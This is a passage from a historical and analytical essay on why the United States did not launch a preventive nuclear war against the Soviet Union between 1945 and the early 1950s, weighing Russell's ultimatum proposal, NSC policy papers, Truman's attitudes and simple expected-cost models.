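Gentile treats these papers as support for preventive war, but most of their proposals look closer to preemption, because the president would have acted against an attack that an enemy was preparing. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs in 1947, so it could not have been preparing an atomic attack, and the new law would have had no immediate use. The law's reach depended on how early in an enemy's preparations it let the president strike. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official survey of the air war against Japan, argued in it that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America. By his definition, the United States could have bombed Soviet atomic plants as soon as it found them. He lost his post in 1950 for saying such things to a newspaper.

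A few officers went further in private. In a classified memorandum of April 1948, Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had advised the Bikini board, strongly advocated preventive war with atomic weapons. But the war plans Broiler and Trojan both assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war, so Perkins is wrong to list them as plans for a surprise attack on it.

### Why a rising rival can cause a war

Most advocates reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that war with it was likely sooner or later, and that the war would be far worse once both sides could destroy cities, so the United States should act while it was still safe to. Much of the argument's force came from the memory of the 1930s. Russell had supported appeasing Hitler and regretted it, and he thought Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambitions.

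The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain such wars as the result of a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. A small example shows how this works. Two countries dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. The stronger country would win a war now with a probability of 0.9, and the winner would keep the prize in both periods. If war costs each side 0.2, fighting now is worth

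2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6

The stronger country's chance of winning a war falls to 0.3 next period. If it waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole prize for this period, worth 1. Next period the rival need only offer what the country could gain by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, less than attacking now, so the stronger country attacks. Both countries would do better if the rival could commit to handing over, say, 0.7 next period, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is strong.

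Levy, another political scientist, writes that shifts in power, even limited ones, are most likely to trigger preventive action when they cross an important military threshold, and he calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example. A Soviet promise not to build a bomb would have been worthless without inspection, so Russell was right to demand an enforceable system. But Stalin faced a commitment problem too. If he had let inspectors find his plants and given up his programme, he would have been weaker in every later dispute, and the United States could not credibly promise not to exploit that.

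### When would a preventive war make sense?

Four numbers are enough for a simple test. Let *q* be the chance of a later war if the United States waits, *C1* the cost of a war now, *C2* the cost of the later war, and *s* the share of the later risk that a strike now would remove. Waiting has an expected cost of *q* × *C2*. Striking costs *C1* for certain and leaves a remaining risk of (1 − *s*) × *q* × *C2*. Striking is cheaper only if

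*q* > *C1* / (*s* × *C2*)

Suppose that a war now would cause 10 units of suffering and a later one 100. If a strike removes all of the later risk, it makes sense when the chance of a later war is above 10 percent. If it removes half, the threshold is 20 percent. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) similarly concludes that attacking first becomes more attractive as the enemy threat becomes more certain and as the advantage of fighting now over fighting later grows.

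| Cost of war now | Share of later risk removed | Chance of later war needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 12% | 83% |
| 30 | 100% | 30% |
| 30 | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 12% | Over 100%, so never |

The advocates' reasoning was strongest on how destructive a later war would be. Russell had already mentioned the possibility of a hydrogen bomb in his article of October 1945, and within fifteen years both sides had weapons that could have killed hundreds of millions of people. A later war might well have been more than ten times as bad as one in 1948, which would lower all the thresholds.

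They greatly underestimated how destructive an immediate war would be. The Harmon committee had expected the planned bombing to kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing a surrender, and the war planners expected to lose most of western Europe. Holloway finds that in 1950 the Soviets had much the same picture of a future war, in which American atomic bombing failed to defeat the Soviet Union and a Soviet offensive pushed the Western powers out of Europe and the Middle East. Such a war could easily have killed more than 10 million people, many of them in the countries the United States was trying to protect.

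After a victory, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet Union from trying again. That would have meant keeping inspectors in the country for as long as the danger lasted, with either soldiers to protect them or a standing threat of renewed bombing. This was hard even in Iraq, a much smaller country. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, observes that Saddam Hussein let inspectors do their job only when an American invasion looked very real. If occupation and inspection cost half a unit a year for forty years, the total cost of acting rises from 10 to 30, as in the lower half of the table.

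The case for a strike is weakest on how much of the risk it would have removed. American planners did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and a government that survived the bombing could have rebuilt them. If a strike had only delayed the Soviet bomb by five years, and the danger was spread evenly over the roughly forty more years that the rivalry lasted, it would have removed about 12 percent of the later risk. The chance of a later war would then have had to exceed 83 percent to justify the strike. Even this estimate may overstate the benefit. An article in Military Strategy Magazine warns that success on the battlefield can leave the attacker less secure, and a Soviet government that had lost seventy cities would have had strong reason to prepare for revenge. A war against the Soviet Union also would not have removed the risk that other countries would build a bomb.

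Russell's answer to this last problem was for the war to end in a world government that would control everyone's weapons, including America's. That would have removed much more of the risk than bombing factories. But it required the United States to win a world war and then give up its sovereignty, which Russell admitted in 1945 was probably utopian.

Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of a later war. In the early 1950s Russell put it at six to four, which means either 60 or 40 percent depending on how he used the betting term. Both are well above the thresholds of 10 and 20 percent. American planners were less gloomy about the near future. Gentile says their early post-war studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, and that if one came it would be through Soviet miscalculation. The comparison with Hitler was misleading if the diplomat George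 Kennan was right. He argued in a 1947 article, quoted by Blitz, that Soviet leaders were under no ideological pressure to hurry because they believed communism would win eventually.

These estimates also left out how American plans might affect Soviet behaviour. Blitz calls preventive war a doctrine that easily becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Stalin had come to expect an American attack, he would have had more reason to attack first once he could.

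The test clearly favours striking if the war would have been short, the strike would have solved the problem permanently, and the chance of a later catastrophe was one in five. It clearly favours waiting if the war would have been long, as the planners expected, and the strike would only have delayed the Soviet bomb, even if a later war was almost certain. The second set of assumptions is much closer to what was known in 1948.

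### Those who feared Moscow most had reason to wait

Quester writes that, paradoxically, people who saw war as inevitable had more reason to hold back until the United States had built up its nuclear forces. A participant quotes his book at length in *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, an online forum discussion. These people thought Stalin might accept the loss of a city or two and still expect to win with his army. They wanted the United States to be able to defeat the Soviet Union whether or not the Soviets had a few bombs, which required many more bombs and bombers than the United States had. According to the forum post, Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command, therefore wanted to delay.

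Russell dreaded the suffering of a nuclear war above everything else and assumed that Stalin could be made to dread it too. On that view, a few dozen bombs were enough, and it hardly mattered whether each bomber returned. Most air force generals, by contrast, wanted to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, which took repeated raids on defended targets.

The generals' view fits the evidence better, at least before 1949. The stockpile was growing so quickly that each year of waiting made a war easier to fight and more likely to succeed. Russell partly recognized this when he wrote in the Marseille letter that it would be "an immeasurable boon" if waiting allowed the West to defend its existing lines in Germany and Italy. But waiting for a force that could win also risked a Soviet atomic test, which he wanted to prevent.

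### Would an ultimatum have been better than an attack?

Russell's proposal was a threat, and a threat that works costs very little. Let *t* be the chance that the Soviet Union gives way. If submission and war would remove the same share of the later risk, an ultimatum makes sense when

*q* > (1 − *t*) × *C1* / (*s* × *C2*)

If the costs stay the same and half of the risk is removed, an 80 percent chance of success lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 4 percent, while a 20 percent chance lowers it only to 16 percent. Russell's case therefore depended heavily on his belief that Stalin would back down.

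The best evidence for that belief was Japan, which had surrendered after losing two cities to atomic bombs. The Office of Net Assessment asks why the United States did not impose the Baruch Plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another. Stalin certainly feared the bomb. But Japan was already losing the war when it was bombed, whereas Stalin had just won one, and he knew how weak the threat was. The spy Klaus Fuchs had told Moscow how few bombs the Americans had, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The bomb had also made Soviet negotiators more stubborn at the London conference of 1945.

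Kennan had warned that "tactless and threatening gestures" could leave the Soviet government unable to yield, even when yielding was the sensible choice. Blitz considers Russell's failure to answer Kennan a weakness in Russell's case. Russell's timing was also odd. From 1945 to 1947, when the United States had at most 13 bombs, he was most confident that Stalin would give in. He began to doubt it in 1948, when bomb production rose sharply.

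A failed ultimatum also leaves the country that issued it worse off than if it had said nothing, because it must either start the war or show that it was bluffing. Russell accepted this, and told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

### Killing people for an uncertain benefit

The test above counts ten deaths that each have a 10 percent chance of happening as equal to one certain death, which many people would reject. The people of Kharkov or Leningrad had not attacked anyone, and the American government would have killed them deliberately to reduce the chance of a war that might never come. Most moral traditions treat such killing as worse than failing to prevent a future war, even when the attack would lead to fewer expected deaths.

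Russell gave the utilitarian reply that a later nuclear war would also kill innocent people, and far more of them. Blackwell compares this to the argument that bombing Hiroshima killed fewer people than an invasion of Japan would have. But in August 1945 the Americans were choosing how to end a war, whereas in 1948 they were at peace with the Soviet Union and an attack would have started one. The traditional legal standard, which Daniel Webster set out as American secretary of state in the 1840s, allows a country to strike first in self-defence only when the danger is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A bomb that the Soviet Union might finish in several years was far from meeting that standard.

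The moral objection is weakest if a later war is nearly certain and a strike would reliably prevent it, because refusing to act would then mean accepting far more deaths. It is much stronger when those judgements are guesses. The CIA had far better information than Russell and was still wrong by several years about when the first Soviet bomb would appear. A rule that lets a government kill a million people based on its own forecasts also lets every other government do so, and by 1955 Soviet leaders could have used the same reasoning to justify a strike on the United States.

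Russell wanted only to threaten war, and the philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Blitz cites, held that it can be right to threaten something that it would be wrong to do. That argument defends a bluff better than it defends Russell, who meant the threat seriously. Perkins notes that Russell expected compliance, but this makes his public position less callous only to the extent that the expectation was reasonable, and it was not reasonable given the small arsenal of 1946 and 1947.

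### Does the peaceful end of the Cold War refute the advocates?

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without the nuclear war that the advocates had feared. Russell had presented the choice as a small war now, a large one later, or submission, which left out the decades of armed coexistence that followed. He had considered that outcome, and even preferred it, but he underestimated its likelihood.

A peaceful outcome is evidence that the danger was lower than he thought, but it doesn't show exactly how low. Suppose one person in 1948 put the chance of a later war at 80 percent and another put it at 10 percent. The first gave peace a 20 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so forty years of peace should make us favour the second by 4.5 to 1. If their estimates had been 20 and 10 percent, the ratio would be only 90 to 80, and the peace would be almost no evidence about which of them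 was right. Yet in the advocates' best case, the choice between waiting and striking depends on whether the chance was 10 or 20 percent. Even a steady risk of 1 percent a year would have added up to about 34 percent over the forty-one years from 1949 to 1990.

Some episodes suggest that the risk was real. Daily Philosophy's *Philosophy and Nuclear Weapons* recounts that on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it could fire a nuclear weapon, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. A launch might not have led to general war, but the episode shows how much could depend on one man. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, an essay on nuclear history, criticizes experts who are confident they know why no thermonuclear war happened. Deterrence may have worked well, or it may have worked badly and people were lucky.

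Later events could also change how people judge the case for preventive war. The Office of Net Assessment points out that a preventive war in the 1940s will look criminally unnecessary if nobody uses nuclear weapons before 2045, but much easier to justify if more cities are destroyed. That fairly describes how opinion would change, though a nuclear attack by some other country would not prove that bombing the Soviet Union in 1948 would have prevented it.

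A preventive war would also have depended on luck. It would have had its own accidents and miscalculations, and nobody can check how it would have turned out. Judging by the American war plans, it was more likely to bring years of fighting across Europe, followed by an attempt to police a country that had lost dozens of its cities, than a quick victory that left the Soviet Union disarmed. The advocates' defenders tend to assume the quick victory when they compare such a war with the real risks of the Cold War.

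## Why did the Truman administration not act on these proposals?

As far as the documents show, nobody formally asked Truman to start a preventive war before August 1949. His advisers expected any war to be long and western Europe to suffer most of the Soviet retaliation, and by late 1948 they thought they could contain the Soviet Union without fighting. Many officials also took it for granted that the United States did not strike first. Truman hated the bomb but said he would use it if he had to, so his feelings explain how he controlled the weapon better than they explain why he didn't start a war.

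### How close the idea came to a decision

Preventive war never became official policy, as Gentile concludes. The proposal that came closest to Truman was from the board that evaluated the Bikini tests, which wanted a law letting the president act before an enemy could. *United States Policies Governing the Use of Certain New Weapons*, a government staff paper apparently written in early 1949, traces what happened to the board's report. In March 1948 the War Council, where James Forrestal met the heads of the armed services, tentatively agreed to publish a version of it. The State Department objected strongly, and the council then advised Truman to keep it from the public. By December the State Department would accept publication if the passages on striking first were removed, but Truman decided not to release the report at all. The officials in this account argued only about publishing the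 report, and none of them asked Truman to adopt the law.

In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked the National Security Council for a policy on "the initiation of atomic warfare". He wanted to know whether the armed forces could count on using the bomb once a war had begun, and who would give the order, not whether the United States should attack first. The council's staff replied in September with *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, known as NSC-30. They recommended that the armed forces plan to use atomic weapons, that the president alone decide whether to use them, and that nobody decide this in advance. According to the 1949 staff paper, the council adopted the first two points on 16 September and rejected the third because it did not want to give up its responsibility for planning.

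Truman approved a broader statement of policy, NSC 20/4, on 24 November. It called for reducing Soviet power until it no longer threatened other countries, and for changing how Moscow behaved abroad (National Security Council, 1948). These ambitious goals were the same in peace and war, but in peacetime the United States was to pursue them "by methods short of war". NSC 20/4 did not discuss the option of starting a war, which a later paper, NSC-68, would discuss and reject in 1950.

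Historians therefore have to explain why an option stayed off the agenda, which is harder than explaining a recorded decision. Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls trying to understand why something did not happen "a methodological nightmare". He is writing about thermonuclear war, but the same difficulty applies here. Officials left no list of reasons for refusing, so most of the causes below are inferences from what they believed.

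### Containment seemed to be working

Truman's advisers were fairly optimistic about Europe in late 1948. The National Security Council thought that without American help over the previous two years, communists would have taken political control of most of western Europe. It now gave them little chance of winning any country west of a line from Lübeck, on the Baltic, to Trieste, on the Adriatic. The council judged that Moscow was probably not planning an attack, but that a war could still start through an incident or a miscalculation. It expected the Soviet Union to be capable of serious atomic air attacks on the United States by 1955 at the latest.

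An official who believed all this had no urgent reason to go to war. A later war looked uncertain, and the government had several years to reduce the risk by less drastic means.

In the same paper, the council said that Soviet aims would remain hostile "indefinitely" and expected Soviet military power to keep growing, which a supporter of preventive war could have taken as a reason to attack early. But the council also listed developments that might offset that growth, including European economic recovery, a western alliance and quarrels between Moscow and its satellites. It was betting that time favoured the West, whereas Bertrand Russell and the other advocates of an ultimatum feared that it favoured Stalin.

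### War-weariness and money

The American public wanted its soldiers home in 1945, and a president who proposed another world war that winter would have had few troops willing to fight it. The American lead in atomic weapons was also least useful then, because the country had so few bombs. War-weariness is a weaker explanation for inaction in 1948, when Congress brought back conscription.

American war-weariness may also have hurried the Soviet programme. Stalin could expect the United States to recover from the war and to have more bombs every year, so he had good reason to finish his own bomb while the Americans were still reluctant to fight.

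Truman wanted a small military budget. For fiscal year 1950 he held it to about $14 billion, roughly half of what the armed services had first requested. The National Security Council supported his caution in NSC 20/4, where it listed both excessive and inadequate spending on arms as dangers to the country. In 1949 its staff repeated the warning in a draft paper, *Measures Required To Achieve U.S. Objectives With Respect to the USSR*, where they called for military readiness that would not "unduly" impair the economy.

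A government this worried about the price of a peacetime army was unlikely to choose a war and an occupation. But Truman set the budget limit himself, and he raised military spending greatly after the Korean War began. The low budgets were therefore mostly a sign of how little his government wanted a war, not a separate obstacle to one.

### Congress and public opinion

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. If Truman had asked for a declaration, the debate would have warned Stalin and given him time to move his army. If he had attacked without one, he would have started the largest war in American history on his own authority, with an election due in November 1948.

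Few Americans objected to the bomb itself. In a Gallup poll of August 1945, 85 percent approved of its use on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. George Allen expected similar attitudes in a future war. His *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* of September 1948 (Allen, 1948) said that public opinion might force the president to use atomic weapons against his will, because the public would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could have avoided.

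The poll and the memorandum both concern a war already under way, so they provide little evidence about support for starting one. NSC-30 expressed less confidence about public opinion in peacetime. It warned that even a decision in favour of using the bomb might place "a moral question" before the American people too early, and said the public should face it only in a real emergency. A president seeking support for a preventive war would have had to raise that question in peacetime, along with the much harder one of whether to start a war.

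### Allies within reach of the Soviet army

In 1948 the Soviet Union could do little direct harm to the United States, but it could do far more to friendly countries. The National Security Council estimated that it could attack the United States with submarines and a limited number of one-way bomber flights. The council also estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months, while heavily bombing Britain.

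The United States also needed Britain's consent to use British air bases. In September 1948 officers briefed Truman on plans to build storage for atomic bombs in Britain, which would save ten days in an emergency.

The western Europeans did want American protection. NSC-30 said that Europe felt secure largely because the bomb offset Soviet military power, and that "every sound citizen" there would condemn the United States if it gave up the weapon on moral grounds. But the bomb protected Europe by making Stalin afraid to invade. If the United States had attacked first, he would have had no reason to keep his army at home. American policy since 1947 had aimed to keep western Europe prosperous and out of Soviet hands, and a preventive war would probably have lost the region within months.

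This is the strongest practical reason for restraint, and it held even in 1949, when the United States had far more bombs.

### Truman's horror at the bomb

In private, Truman spoke of atomic weapons with disgust. Alex Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) collects many of these remarks. In the spring of 1948, Truman told the Atomic Energy Commission, "I certainly don't want to have to use them again, ever." In May, after Pacific tests of more powerful designs, he said that the growing stockpile was enough to wipe out a good part of the world.

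Truman stated his reluctance to use the bomb most plainly at the White House on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Berlin blockade. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, had come to ask for military custody of the bombs. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, mentioned a Los Alamos scientist who thought the country ought not to use the weapon. Truman said he agreed, unless the country absolutely had to. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Truman then said, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." It was used, he said, "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people", so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

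Lilienthal's account is good but imperfect evidence. *Meeting with the President* (1948), his original notes, shows that he began dictating as soon as he returned to his office and finished the next morning. But he was arguing one side of the dispute, and Truman's words supported it. A much shorter minute, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), apparently from Forrestal's diary, does not mention women and children. It records Truman saying that the responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he intended to keep it.

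*Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, a review of the book, summarizes how Wellerstein traces Truman's attitude back to August 1945. Truman approved Hiroshima as a target in the mistaken belief that it was a military base rather than a city. The second bomb, on Nagasaki, seems to have surprised him. The next day he ordered a halt to atomic bombing, citing the horror of killing so many people. Wellerstein argues that he then spent much of his presidency trying to make sure atomic bombs were never used again.

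The halt is the best evidence for this view because it was an action and came before anyone was arguing about the Cold War. But it required little sacrifice, since Japan had offered to surrender on one condition that same day. For the years that followed, the case depends heavily on private remarks, many of them recorded in Lilienthal's diary. Ross also finds Wellerstein's treatment of 1945 to 1950 brisker than his chapters on Hiroshima and Korea.

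Truman's horror of the bomb did not stop him from authorizing the 1948 tests. He told the commission that until the country was sure about peace "there's nothing else to do". That September he told military leaders he prayed he would never have to decide to use the bomb, but that nobody should doubt he would use it if necessary. He seems to have thought of it as a weapon of last resort, as the Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box* puts it. Even that attitude rules out a preventive war, which a government starts while it still has other choices.

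### Civilian custody and presidential control

The armed services wanted custody of the bombs for practical reasons. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before they used it. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that its staff understood the bombs better and that the real question was civilian control. Two days after the July meeting, Truman told his cabinet that the commission would keep them.

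Civilian custody of the bombs could not have stopped Truman from starting a preventive war, since he could have signed an order for their release within a day. The *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) quotes the clause of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought necessary.

Custody kept the decision away from the officers most interested in striking first. Royall had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorize atomic attacks themselves, but under NSC-30 only the president could do so. *Containing the Atom* (Pauly 2010) describes the creation of the commission as a bureaucratic check on military decision-making, and this check probably reduced the risk that a commander would act alone in a crisis such as Berlin.

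Wellerstein argues that Truman took this power to prevent the bomb's use. Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb* quotes his conclusion that Truman "wanted the power to make sure they were not used again". But restraint then depended on one man. A president who agreed with General Leslie Groves that the United States should destroy any rival's atomic programme would have had the same authority.

### The government that bombed Japan

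The strongest objection to any moral explanation is that Truman's government had already killed huge numbers of civilians in Japan, and by 1949 it planned to do the same in seventy Soviet cities if war came. Gentile quotes the army planner George Lincoln, who wrote that in another war the country "must count on the use of atomic weapons".

Moral doubts hardly show up in the planning. Crankshaft, a 1948 war plan, considered replacing attacks on Soviet industry with a massive attack on the Soviet people. The planners decided against this because they did not know whether killing civilians would break an enemy's will.

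Wellerstein's argument that Truman misunderstood Hiroshima answers only part of the objection, because by 1948 Truman knew exactly what the bomb did to a city and still said he would use it if necessary.

A better reply is that Americans judged starting a war and fighting one by different standards. Philosophers have long distinguished when a country may go to war from what it may do once it is fighting. By 1945 the American government had become very permissive about how it fought. It could accept almost any bombing of a country that had attacked it and still think it wrong to attack first. Truman wrote in his memoirs, which Gentile quotes, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

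Memoirs are weak evidence, and Gentile warns that Truman was reading later ideas about deterrence back into these years. But the distinction also appears in the 1948 policy papers. NSC 20/4 sets out one list of aims for peacetime and a harsher one for wartime, and NSC-30 lets the president use atomic weapons only after war has begun.

The reply keeps the moral explanation plausible by changing the objection from killing civilians to starting wars. If killing civilians had been the main obstacle, it should have weighed just as heavily against the war plans, whereas an objection to starting wars is consistent with both the plans and the restraint.

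### Three scholarly explanations

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons partly by a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using them first is wrong. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she stresses that the taboo is this belief, not non-use itself. She argues that anti-nuclear movements, the United Nations and countries without the bomb did much to create the taboo, while the United States government resisted it. A United Nations commission on conventional arms introduced the category "weapons of mass destruction", which set atomic bombs apart from ordinary ones. Tannenwald thinks a tentative taboo was emerging before the 1960s, so her explanation does not require it to have been strong in 1948.

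Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs, also political scientists, find in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that only very powerful states and weak states without a firm guarantee of protection decide the bomb is essential to their security. In *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), they add that a state needs the opportunity to build a bomb as well as the wish to have one. A rival can take that opportunity away by attacking, but it will do so only if a war would harm it less than living with the new bomb.

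By this logic, the Soviet Union was able to get its bomb because it was too strong to attack without unacceptable losses. Avey's estimate in *The Soviet Union versus the United States* that the two countries had roughly equal conventional power, despite America's much larger economy, supports this.

A third group of accounts stresses American ideas about striking first. Gentile describes a powerful ideal of never striking the first blow, which led officers to argue for preventive war in cryptic terms. Gavin points out that until 1950 American strategy had generally been to let an enemy strike first, then mobilize slowly and win a long war.

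| Explanation | Why the United States held back | What we should see | Fit with 1945–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenwald | A growing belief that using the bomb is wrong | Reluctance to use it even in a war | Good for Truman's private remarks, poor for the war plans and NSC-30 |
| Debs and Monteiro | War would have cost more than a Soviet bomb | More interest in war as it becomes cheaper | Good for the military estimates, but the main policy papers never weigh these costs |
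| Ideas about striking first | Starting a war is wrong | Readiness to use the bomb if attacked; proposals to strike first described as defence | Good for the war plans and the Bikini report |

The plans for using the bomb in wartime are the strongest evidence against the taboo explanation. If officials had already thought atomic weapons unusable, they would not have built their whole strategy around them, and NSC-30 would not have called it "dangerously delusive" to consider limiting their use without an international agreement. Royall did report in May 1948 that some people in the government questioned the bomb on moral grounds, but this belief influenced Truman more than it influenced policy.

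The advocates' language supports the third explanation. In his letter on the Bikini report, Forrestal called striking first "retaliation", and General Orvil Anderson called it defence. The 1949 staff paper refers to the country's "traditional policy" of not attacking an aggressor before it attacks. A government that cared only about the practical drawbacks of attacking first would not have needed such careful wording. But the wording also shows that the ideal was flexible, because officials who redefine aggression can attack first and still believe they are not the aggressors.

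The growth of the stockpile made an atomic attack far more practical between 1946 and 1949, yet the Truman administration came no closer to deciding on preventive war. The expected losses from such a war could still explain this, because the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in either year. The CIA's forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953 also made waiting seem to carry little risk. A government that weighed only the likely gains and losses would probably have held back as well.

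From 1945 to 1947, a war would have been nearly hopeless, which is enough to explain why the administration did not start one, whatever Truman thought of the idea. By 1949 the United States might have won a long war, but its allies would have suffered terribly. That was still a good reason to decide against war, but it does not fully explain why the question never came up in two major policy reviews. The most likely explanation is the habit of thinking that the United States did not start wars.

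## Did restraint continue once the United States had hundreds of bombs?

Restraint continued as the American stockpile grew from about 300 bombs in 1950 to 1,700 in 1954. Neither Truman nor Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, attacked the Soviet Union or used an atomic bomb in the Korean War. A shortage of bombs therefore cannot fully explain American restraint. Officials discussed preventive war more openly in these years than during the monopoly, because the Soviet test meant that the time for such a war was limited. But the Soviet Union could now retaliate with atomic bombs, first against western Europe and later against America, which gave the United States a new practical reason for restraint as the shortage of bombs eased.

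### The two arsenals

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs, later estimate | Soviet bombs, CIA forecast of 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 | 200 |

The American totals are official. The later estimates of Soviet totals come from the Natural Resources Defense Council and may be too high for the first years, since other historians estimate that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951. The last column shows what Washington expected.

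The United States also became much better at delivering its bombs. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that in June 1950 all the aircraft that could carry them were in the continental United States. Strategic Air Command thought it would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission. By 1953 it had jet bombers and more overseas bases, and the navy had aircraft carriers that could launch atomic attacks.

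The main Soviet bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the B-29. It could bomb western Europe and return, but it could reach most of the United States only on a one-way flight. Dingman notes that the other way to deliver a bomb was to smuggle it into an American harbour on a merchant ship. American officers expected the bomber threat to grow quickly. In April 1950 General Kenney (1950), Curtis LeMay's predecessor at Strategic Air Command, told the head of the air force that the Soviets could easily have 1,500 of these bombers by mid-1952, but the Soviets built only about 850 in all.

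A rough calculation shows how the danger of retaliation grew. Suppose that an American surprise attack destroyed half of the Soviet bombs on the ground and that 30 percent of the rest reached a city. By the later estimates, fewer than one bomb would have arrived in 1950, seven or eight in 1952, and more than twenty in 1954. Most would have fallen on America's allies. For an official who wanted a war, the best moment was probably around 1952, when the United States had nearly four times as many bombs as the Offtackle war plan had called for and the Soviet Union could still do little to American cities.

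### NSC-68 considers a war

In January 1950 Truman approved research on a hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the drafting, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*. Truman received the paper, NSC-68, on 7 April. NSC-68 warned the National Security Council that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years, and it treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger.

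A government with a deadline of 1954 had a reason to consider acting before then. In the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Nitze's team compared four courses of action: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. Supporters of war thought that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was avoiding all-out force only because it did not yet suit Soviet interests. Some also doubted that democracies would mobilize enough to push back Soviet power without the crisis of a war. Nitze's team called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

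They rejected it partly for the reason the Harmon committee had given a year earlier, that bombing would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army. In their assessment for the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs added that Soviet forces could now probably hit targets in North America with atomic bombs.

The drafters also objected on moral and political grounds. They expected Americans to support the war once it began, but thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". They also expected many people to doubt that the war was just, especially in western Europe after a Soviet occupation, which would make it hard for a victorious United States to build a stable international order. They concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless it was clearly a response to a Soviet attack that was under way or imminent. This allowed preemption,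 and they wanted American forces to strike before the Soviet attack landed if they could.

They also ruled out an ultimatum of the kind Bertrand Russell had wanted, writing that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into an agreement.

NSC 68 is better evidence about motives than anything from the monopoly years, because in it officials wrote down their reasons for restraint. It does not clearly show how much each reason mattered, since the military objection would have been enough without the moral one. Nitze also hoped that Truman would publish the paper to win support for military spending, so he may have written the moral passages partly for the public. But the government kept it secret until 1975, and NSC 68 treats the moral and political objections as decisive, even though a purely military rejection would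 have been easier to defend to generals.

### Matthews, Anderson and Truman's broadcast

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and Truman sent American troops to fight under the United Nations flag. Two months later Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", as Gentile quotes him. Americans, he said, would become "the first aggressors for peace". The State Department promptly disowned the speech.

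A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if someone gave him the order. He was probably overconfident, since the Harmon committee had not known enough about the Soviet atomic plants to assign any bombs to them. The air force suspended him on 1 September, and according to Time it later put him in charge of a wing in Texas that trained aircraft mechanics. Matthews kept his job until 1951, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland.

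Truman replied to them indirectly in a radio and television broadcast on the evening of Anderson's suspension. In the seventh of eight statements of American aims and beliefs, he said that the United States did not believe in preventive war, which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950). In the same speech he announced plans to increase the armed forces from about 1.5 million people to nearly 3 million.

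Truman had a diplomatic motive for saying this. He was asking other countries to send troops to Korea in the name of resisting aggression, and could hardly let his own officials recommend it. Still, the broadcast made it much harder for him to change course later. Other officers also learned from Anderson's suspension to keep quiet, so the small number of public advocates after 1950 is weak evidence of how many people agreed with Anderson.

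### How far the idea reached into policy

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article published in the winter of 1988–89, that preventive war thinking was surprisingly widespread in the government, especially in the air force. After the Soviet test, American officials knew that their nuclear advantage was temporary and worried about what would happen once it was gone. Trachtenberg had not expected to find such widespread support for the idea, Richard Betts observes in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), a discussion of one of Trachtenberg's later books.

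According to Trachtenberg, American willingness to take risks depended on more than the number of bombs. In 1950 and 1951 officials thought the United States was too weak for a general war, despite its atomic lead, and wanted to avoid a showdown until rearmament had produced results. By 1953 rearmament had done so, and they were more willing to escalate. They also knew that this period of strength would end when the Soviet Union had enough bombs and bombers to devastate American cities.

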